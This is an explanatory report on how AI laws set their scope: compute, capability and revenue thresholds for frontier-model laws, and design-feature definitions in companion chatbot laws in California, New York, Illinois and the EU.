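# How a law defines which AI systems it covers: computing power, capability, features, users and usage

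## What a scope clause does and what it can turn on

Every law on artificial intelligence needs a scope clause, the provision that defines which systems, services or companies the law covers. The fact that brings a particular product or company under the law is called the trigger. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, mostly use triggers based on the computing power used in training, the model's abilities or the developer's size. Laws on chatbots follow older laws on young people's use of social media, with triggers based on the product's design, who uses it and how much they use it.

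California passed one law of each kind in 2025, and two hypothetical products show how differently those laws apply. The first is a companion app from a company of five people. Its chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner and remembers earlier conversations, and it runs on a small model trained with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for a leading one. The second is a very large general-purpose model that its developer licenses only to research laboratories, where a few hundred scientists use it.

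The app falls under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. That law has no minimum for computing power, revenue or number of users, so offering the app to one person in California is enough for the law to apply. The state's frontier-model law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, does not cover the app. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the app's model was trained with far fewer.

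The outcome is reversed for the laboratory model. SB 53 covers its developer from the day training begins, before any laboratory has signed a contract and however few users the model has. SB 243 probably does not apply, because it excludes bots that customers use only for purposes such as internal research. Without that exclusion, the model may fit the law's wording about meeting social needs, since a large general model could well keep up a warm conversation night after night.

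Both results make sense given the harm each law is meant to prevent. SB 53 is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A model that could help make a biological weapon is dangerous even with very few users. SB 243 is largely about suicide, self-harm and sexual content, where a small model can do as much damage as a large one.

### Scope and duties

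The scope clause determines whether a law applies at all, but the duties in the law often have conditions of their own. SB 243 requires every operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, but the operator has to send reminders to take a break every three hours only to users it knows are minors. The law still covers an app whose users are all adults, but its operator doesn't have to send the reminders. Similarly, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with a new model, but only those with revenue above $500 million have to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

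A drafter who wants to spare small firms can leave them out of the scope clause or include them and give them lighter duties. An excluded firm has no duties under the law, while a firm with light duties still has to report something, so the regulator at least knows that it exists.

A law can use the same kind of fact to set its scope or to define what it requires or prohibits. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a New York law of October 2026 that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a companion chatbot interacts with a child under 18. The term "companion chatbot" sets the law's scope, the child's age triggers the prohibition, and the listed features are what the company must not offer. Another legislature could have used some of those features to define which chatbots its law covers.

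*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to word state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that these laws differ significantly in which products they cover.

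In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) divide the drafter's work into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric should trigger the law, and what to require above that value. Only the last question is about duties, but the answers depend on one another. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that more burdensome ones need a metric that tracks the risk more closely.

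### Tests of a good definition

A scope clause is only as good as the definitions of the words in it. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew six requirements for such definitions from EU and US law:

- A definition must not be over-inclusive, which means covering things that lack the risk. "Systems that achieve goals in the world" covers a program that plays games.
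- It must not be under-inclusive, which means missing things that have the risk. The same phrase leaves out a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal.
- It must be precise enough to give a clear yes or no. "Acts rationally" does not, since nobody can say how often a system has to choose the best action to qualify.
- It must be understandable, in principle even to people without expert knowledge. "Able to physically manipulate its environment" passes.
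- It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have. A definition built on the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, would oblige courts to stage the test in case after case.
- It should be flexible enough to outlast technical change. A law tied to reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, may miss whatever method comes next.

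Schuett ties the first four requirements to general principles of law, such as proportionality and legal certainty (in the United States, the rule against vague statutes). He treats practicability and flexibility as good drafting practice. The requirements also conflict with each other, because a broader description of a technique will last longer but be less precise.

Schuett then applied the list to the term "artificial intelligence", using definitions by computer scientists, legal scholars and governments. He finds these definitions over-inclusive, often under-inclusive, and vague. In his view, it is debatable whether they are understandable or practicable, and they clearly pass only on flexibility. He doubts that better wording would help, because the term covers systems with very different risks, which need different treatment. He answers the objection that courts cope with vague words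 all the time by arguing that some words are vaguer than others and "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve it.

Practitioners made the same complaint about the EU's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) concluded that the draft's definition would class almost all software as AI. Schuett viewed the draft more favorably in a later revision of his paper. He called its definition of AI an "empty shell" because annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined which systems the rules applied to.

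California's SB 243 defines "artificial intelligence" and its SB 53 defines "artificial intelligence model" in identical words, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Yet SB 243 covers companion apps, while SB 53 covers models built by AI labs. The difference comes entirely from the terms built on that shared definition, such as "companion chatbot", "operator" and "frontier developer". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of AI definitions, finds the same pattern across many laws. It adds that a law aimed at an old harm such as discrimination may not need to define AI at all.

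Schuett would have lawmakers start from the risk and define its main sources instead of defining "AI". Those sources are how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. By his own scoring, none of these is enough alone, so he combines them, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". This is more precise, but each added condition also excludes some systems. A police force could avoid that law by buying a system trained in another way. The approach is also harder to use for general-purpose models, because their uses are not settled when training starts.

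### Six triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thresholds for frontier models based on the developer, the cost of the model (which includes computing power), the model's properties and its impact. It suggests comparing them by when the quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Adding the triggers used in the chatbot and social media laws gives a drafter six to choose from.

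A compute threshold is based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. Developers can estimate the total before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and in principle the data center's owner can verify it without seeing the model's inner details. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical check on the figures developers report. The total also excludes computing done after training, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses while it answers.

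A capability threshold uses test results, such as how well a model finds weaknesses in software. The tests require a trained model, so the threshold comes too late for rules about training but in time for rules about release. The developer gets the results first, and outside evaluators can repeat the tests if they get access.

Developer thresholds are usually based on revenue, staff numbers or research spending. These figures are known before a model exists, and they appear in company accounts that auditors and tax authorities also see. However, Bommasani and colleagues warn that such thresholds can miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cover large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI.

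A feature trigger depends on how a product is designed or behaves, such as whether it remembers past chats or lets the user scroll endlessly. The company knows its own design before release, and anyone with an account can see much of it afterwards. Being this visible is an advantage over the other triggers, although, unlike an endless feed, a chatbot can behave differently from one conversation to the next.

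A user trigger makes coverage depend on who uses the product or is likely to use it. A company can judge the likely audience before release from the product's design and marketing, but it learns who actually uses it only afterwards. Even then, it may have users' names and payment details but no reliable record of their ages.

Usage triggers depend on the number of people, visits or hours of use, which can be measured only after release. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that runs a service can measure usage from its logs, but the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many people use it.

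| Trigger | What counts | Earliest reliable knowledge | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Developer; data center owner |
| Capability | Test results | After training, before release | Developer; evaluators with access |
| Developer | Revenue, staff, spending | Before training | Company; auditors and tax authorities |
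| Feature | Design and behavior | Before release | Company; partly visible to any user |
| User | Likely or actual users, often by age | Likely users before release, actual users after | Company, often without ages |
| Usage | Number of users, frequency, time spent | After release | Whoever runs the service |

A law that requires action before launch must use a trigger that developers can assess before launch, even if user numbers would track the harm better. Bommasani and colleagues point out that it is hard to demand careful handling of training data from a developer who learns only after release that the law applies.

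Who holds the data also matters because, if only the company can tell whether the law covers it, the company can quietly decide that it is not covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York policy on AI as a warning of how widespread this can become.

### Why every threshold is a proxy

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whatever is above it. US banking law, for example, treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important. A sharp line fits most risks poorly because they vary continuously. A model trained with one percent more computing power than the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one trained with one percent less, but the law places duties only on the first model's developer.

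The quantity a law measures is a proxy for the risk the law is meant to address. Heim and Koessler explain how computing power relates to risk. More computing power tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these links is loose, and the overall relationship weakens with each one. If, purely for illustration, each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected computing power to risk, the two would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, in a simple linear model. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want it used only as a first filter, followed by closer examination of the models it flags.

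The other triggers are also imperfect proxies. Memory of past chats is used as a proxy for emotional dependence, and a person's eighteenth birthday as a proxy for a change in vulnerability that happens over years. The number of users is a measure of how far a harm could spread, but a poor guide to how bad it would be for each person.

Proxies also become outdated as technology improves. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, the government raised it repeatedly, and the measure itself eventually became useless. A standard that moves with the technology does not fully solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best,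 and acknowledges that a slowdown in progress would sharply change how many systems fall within a time-based limit.

Raising or lowering a threshold only trades over-inclusion against under-inclusion. To reduce both, a drafter needs a closer proxy or a second one. If the drafter adds a second, the choice between "and" and "or" determines which error it reduces. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used each at different stages. As Bullock and colleagues recount, an early draft covered models above a compute threshold *or* with comparable performance, so that efficient models would not be missed. The final text covered only models above the threshold *and* above a set training cost, to avoid burdening models that were cheap to train.

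Bommasani and colleagues would choose the metric to suit the law's purpose: staff numbers or revenue to shelter startups, test results to prevent misuse, and measures of impact to limit large-scale disruption. They also want lawmakers to be able to change both the metric and its threshold later. Even then, lawmakers will deliberately leave out some systems that the law's purpose would cover. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, but leaves them to future legislation.

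## Setting a threshold by computing power, capability or company size

The frontier-AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all start from the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's main threshold is a tenth of the American one, and only the American laws also consider the company's revenue. None of the four laws uses a test score as a threshold, although the EU uses its compute figure as a stand-in for a definition based on capability.

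### The rules in force

The EU's AI Act has two categories of model, each with a different figure for training compute. The Act defines the broader category, the general-purpose AI model, by its ability to do many distinct tasks, without giving a number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the figure at more than 10²³ FLOP, for a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission had first proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because its examples of models under 10²³ came from academics and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

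The 10²³ FLOP figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less compute than the figure falls inside it.

The narrower category is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", whose developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

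According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, which Bullock and colleagues summarize as technical inputs such as parameters and data, results on benchmarks and other tests, and other factors such as the number of users.

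The American state laws have no such ways into or out of coverage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, shows that California's threshold of 10²⁶ counts both integer and floating-point operations. The threshold applies only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

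New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this combination with California's two tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, uses the same two figures as California.

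| Rule | Training compute | Company test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10²³ FLOP, plus language, image or video output (indicative) | None | August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption), or designation | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million revenue, for heavier duties | January 2026 |
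| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Bullock and colleagues note that the number was a placeholder in the order. The order's main definition described dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, and the Commerce Department was to work out the technical conditions. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The three states adopted the 10²⁶ figure without the lower threshold for biological models.

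### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb gives the total for most language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Many large models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction.

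Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold but only 12 percent of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

The Commission chose its lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to match a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Under the formula, a model of that size reaches the figure at about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission preferred compute to separate limits on size and data because compute combines the two in one number.

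A model's computing total depends on what the law counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there was no agreed standard when it was written. Estimates usually covered only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, varied body of data. The EU counts all computing meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). The American laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but do not mention synthetic data.

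These rules can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10²⁴ model used another model of the same size to generate three trillion of the training tokens. Generating text takes only the two prediction operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add another 5 percent of the main run, or 4.5 × 10²³, the total comes to 1.005 × 10²⁵. That is over the EU threshold, but a developer who counted only the main run would put the model 10 percent below it.

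Most developers are not close to the compute threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that compute totals typically differ by orders of magnitude, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. A company will usually know which side of the threshold it is on, even if the counting rules leave some questions open.

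A law that sets a computing power threshold also needs a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. In the EU, such a company becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power for the model. Under that wording, a company that lightly adapts another developer's large model probably does not qualify. Illinois's shorter definition is less explicit on this point.

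### The case for compute

Lennart Heim set out the main arguments for using training compute as a threshold in the first version of *Training Compute Thresholds* in April 2024. Training compute is linked to performance by regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. It is easy to calculate, and a developer who knows the figure in advance can secure the model against theft during training. It is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who cuts training compute will usually end up with a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to change without changing the model's general capabilities.

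Finally, Heim argues that compute thresholds mostly exempt small companies, because cost rises in proportion to compute. He assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour. At that price, if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $125 million. Few companies could spend that on one training run in 2024. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $12.5 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. Both costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers companies with smaller budgets.

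Arnold and Bernardo argue that compute is clearer than the alternatives and follows risk closely enough to be useful. Heim wants the threshold to give governments an early view of models that might pose risks to society as a whole, and he would leave most other harms to laws on particular uses.

### Why the fit with risk loosens

Even supporters of compute thresholds accept that a fixed number goes out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held from October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, to December 2026, the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 19. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would then take about 5 × 10²⁴, or half the EU's threshold.

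At the same time, the compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the same article. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large models that are no longer exceptional while missing small ones that are now as capable as older, much larger models.

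Whether to raise or lower the threshold over time depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. Both the EU's definition and SB 53 seem to have this purpose, and SB 53's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But if the law is meant to prevent a particular harm, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model comes out.

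The best argument for keeping the threshold aimed at the most advanced models anyway is that dangerous abilities appear in them first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible work on these models could give society time to develop defenses before the same abilities spread to cheaper ones, though this helps only if somebody uses that time to build them.

The best-known example of an efficient model is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it on its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pre-training, a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. The EU could designate a model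 like this by a separate decision, but the American laws have no provision for covering it.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Capability also depends on what people do with a model after training.

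The largest gap in the thresholds is that they do not count computing done when a model is used, such as producing many answers and picking the best, or reasoning at length before replying. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that works longer on each answer. The paper gives these numbers as a possibility rather than a measurement, so they illustrate the problem but do not establish its size.

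Adding the compute used to answer users to the compute used in training would mostly measure popularity, because a popular model can use far more compute answering users than it took to train. The compute used for a single answer would be a better guide to capability, but users can often turn it up or down.

Arnold and Bernardo reply that training compute still matters because, at any fixed amount of computing per answer, the model with more training tends to do better. This is a good reason to keep ranking models by training compute, but it does not show that 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ is still the right threshold, since models at every level of training compute may have become more dangerous.

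Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a specialized model is. A model trained mainly on gene sequences could be dangerous in biology even if its training used a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for such models. The American state laws probably wouldn't cover one even if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, because they apply only to models trained on broad data for general output.

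### Thresholds based on capability

A capability threshold avoids much of this trouble because it measures something closer to the danger. It would cover a capable model trained efficiently enough to fall below a compute threshold, and it would leave out a large model that turned out to be mediocre. It can also account for computing power applied when the model is used, as long as testers give the model as much computing time as a determined user would.

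A drafter can write a capability threshold in general terms or as a specific test. The main definition in Executive Order 14110 was general. It covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security or public health, and models that someone could easily modify to reach that level, even if the developer had added safeguards. This definition was close to the risks the order was meant to address, but a developer could not be sure whether its own model qualified. Bullock and colleagues think that specific criteria are better suited to regulations, which agencies can update, and that statutes will more typically describe the capability in general terms.

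Heim notes that benchmarks can go out of date quickly, so a law that names one may soon cover nearly every new model. When the Commission defined general-purpose models, it decided that a precise list of capabilities and tasks was not feasible. It wanted conditions that many companies, including small ones, could check easily. It left open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

Another approach is to compare models with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a model "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a similar definition, which avoids the need for a numerical threshold. But a company's status then depends on its competitors, and a model can leave the category without having changed. Tests of general ability can also miss specialized models, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests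 adding separate thresholds for particular dangers. A model would qualify by meeting any one of them.

According to the report, proxies are imperfect but easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which probably helps explain why laws more often use compute, revenue or spending.

Arnold and Bernardo would use compute as a first filter, then test the capabilities of the models above the threshold. The EU does something similar when it lets a developer above the 10²⁵ threshold argue that its model is not among the most capable. In the American laws, the capability test is part of the duties. A large frontier developer has to say in its published safety framework which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic and how it checks for them. The state decides which companies must do this, but each company chooses its own capability thresholds. A vague capability test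 is less of a problem here than in a scope clause, because a company that misjudges its model is still covered by the law. However, the compute filter still misses efficient models, since nobody has to test a model that falls below it.

### Thresholds based on the company

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and the Yale legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that frontier AI law should regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. They suggested that a company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether the law covers it.

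A threshold based on a company's spending is appealing partly because it covers every way of improving a model, including longer training, synthetic data and more computing per answer, so it does not depend on which technique developers currently favor. It also suits risks that do not come from any one product. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, argues that auditors should look at a company's security, governance and computing hardware as well as its models, since harm can arise from a model that the company never releases. Some duties in SB 53 already apply to the company as a whole. Large developers have to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

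Arnold and Bernardo disagree with Ball and Ramakrishnan about what should trigger coverage. They think the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, "who vary considerably", so they prefer compute combined with other metrics, at least for now. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about duties is compatible with Arnold and Bernardo's position on scope, because a law can use a compute threshold to identify developers and then regulate how the whole company behaves.

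The choice of financial measure also matters. Suppose a new laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors, has sales of $100 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It counts as a frontier developer in all three states, but its sales are too low for it to count as a large one. It therefore has only the lighter duties, though it could easily afford the heavier ones. An established manufacturer with high enough sales would have both sets of duties if it trained the same model as a side project.

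A threshold based on research spending would treat the two more alike. But lawmakers would first have to define AI research spending, including which salaries and chips count, while revenue is already a standard figure in company accounts. A revenue threshold is also slow to reflect changes, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year.

New York's original test was $100 million in computing costs, which reflected how much work went into a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its replacement for large developers, a test of $500 million in revenue. Revenue is a better guide to who can afford an audit than to whose model is dangerous. SB 53 uses it mainly to judge what developers can afford, and so how much to ask of those that have already passed the compute test. Under the law's instructions for reviewing its revenue-based definition,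 the definition should apply to "well-resourced" developers, which leaves room to recommend investment or spending as a measure instead.

### Who can change the number

A law that sets a numerical threshold also has to specify who can change it. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without repeating the full legislative process. The Commission must do so "when necessary" to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim objects to the mention of hardware because cheaper chips make 10²⁵ FLOP easier to afford but do not change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

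The Commission has been slow to use the power. By July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The following February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change. In September *Beyond Training* listed the threshold in force as 10²⁵, a figure that dates from 2023, and by then the Commission could fine companies covered by it.

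California's SB 53, by contrast, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must consider much the same criteria that Bommasani and colleagues suggest for comparing thresholds. New York and Illinois will get official reports that may recommend changes, starting in 2028 and 2029. New York's new AI office can also write rules to implement the law, but Bullock and colleagues note that a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute.

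The EU's regulator can change the threshold but has no deadline for doing so, while California sets a deadline but lets its regulator only recommend changes. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have gone further than SB 53. The text that Bullock and colleagues reproduce let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, with 10²⁶ remaining in force until it did. The only part the agency could not change was the $100 million cost test. This conflicts with Arnold and Bernardo's statement that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an adjustment for inflation.

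Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", but they see three reasons why legislators hesitate to allow it. They propose reviews at fixed intervals because companies want to be able to plan, and more staff and access to experts because state agencies may lack the expertise. Legislators also worry that an agency will extend the law to things they never intended, so Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause that limits future changes to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one field. An agency could then not use a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots.

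### Harms that depend on the product

Adjusting these numbers would not make them suitable for harms that come from a product's design or audience. The maker of the companion app described earlier could switch from its small model to a leading one, paying to access it over the internet. The compute used to train the app's model would then be above every threshold in force, but the app's maker would still not be a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms this for New York, whose law does not cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models.

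The developer of the underlying model would be covered, but its duties mostly concern other kinds of harm. The American laws' minimum of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured applies to a single incident. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 60 teenagers over a year, those would be 60 separate incidents. The app's maker makes the decisions that matter most in such cases, such as giving the chatbot a romantic personality or advertising it to 15-year-olds. Those decisions can't be identified from the model's training compute, its test scores or any company's revenue.

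As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require frontier developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. The bill would require the same of any "large chatbot provider", a separate category with its own trigger.

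## Defining a chatbot by its design features

A law on companion chatbots has to describe the product, because no numerical threshold separates a chatbot that acts as a friend from one that books flights. Drafters have defined companion chatbots by what they can do, how they behave or what their makers designed them for. Several states have stopped trying to distinguish companions from other chatbots and cover almost any conversational AI that the public can use.

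### The laws so far

*The Chatbot Moment* (2026), an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, lists five states that passed chatbot laws in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. In early 2026 the Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals. A later edition of its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

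Far fewer bills became law. In the summer, an earlier edition of the tracker listed enacted laws in 15 states (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). In September, Tobey and colleagues compared the companion chatbot laws of 12 of these states. The other three, Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, have other kinds of laws (Utah's is about mental health chatbots). In September 2026, only New York, California and Hawaii had companion chatbot laws in force, and the laws in the other nine of the 12 states take effect in 2027. California and New York each added a second, stricter law that autumn.

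*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorted the bills' definitions of chatbots into eleven types in February. Five types are for chatbots in general. The widest covers any automated system that simulates conversation, which could include old customer-service programs that follow a script. The narrowest covers only human-like chatbots that children are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users. Three more types are for mental health chatbots. One covers any AI that provides therapy that requires a license, another covers systems built to give counseling, and the third covers systems that talk like a therapist and give users reason to believe they are getting treatment.

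The remaining three types are for companion chatbots, the subject of about half the chatbot bills introduced in 2026. Gluck and Fryc call them capability-based, which follows California's SB 243; behavior-based, which follows New York's 2025 law (S-3008C); and intent-based, which follows the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate. The labels don't fit exactly, because New York's definition also depends on design and a Senate committee has since removed intent from the GUARD Act.

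| Definition | Elements that must all be present | Alternatives, any one of which is enough |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Natural-language interface; adaptive, human-like responses; ability to meet a user's social needs | Disputable, because of the word "including" |
| New York S-3008C | Design that simulates a sustained, human-like relationship; memory of earlier sessions; unprompted emotional questions; continuing dialogue on personal matters | None |
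| GUARD Act as introduced, October 2025 | Open-ended chatbot; adaptive, human-like responses; design that encourages or facilitates a listed kind of interaction | Interpersonal or emotional interaction; friendship; companionship; therapeutic communication |
| GUARD Act as amended, May 2026 | Open-ended chatbot; manner that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction | Persistent signs of affection; exchanges involving the user's emotional disclosures; a lasting persona presented as a sentient being, character or social entity |

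### What the product can do

Almost every chatbot built on a large language model has a natural-language interface and gives adaptive, human-like responses. Coverage under SB 243 therefore depends on whether the chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", a phrase the law does not define. Under the law, a chatbot can meet those needs in ways that include showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

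The word "including" in that definition can be read in two ways. US courts usually treat it as introducing examples, in which case the law covers a chatbot that retains nothing after a session ends, as long as it meets social needs in some other way. If both features are instead part of the definition, the law doesn't cover that chatbot. A company could support this narrower reading by pointing to SB 243's rule on suicide protocols, where the legislature wrote "including, but not limited to". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims paraphrased the two features with "or" between them, although the statute has "and". A drafter can avoid the dispute by writing either "including but not limited to" or "by both".

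The best argument for a capability test is that it covers chatbots based on the harm they can do. A teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot is harmed just as much if its maker intended something else, and the maker cannot avoid the law by changing its advertising. Outsiders can also test the product without the company's help.

The drawback is a very wide scope. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, the lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned that the "broad definition" could reach AI assistants with "seemingly innocuous purposes". Bass, Berry & Sims concluded that, outside the law's exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it counts as a companion, and that the definition will probably reach more products as AI improves. A fixed compute threshold also covers more systems over time. A drafter in early 2025 could have pictured a handful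 of apps, but by the end of 2026 the same definition probably covers every leading assistant.

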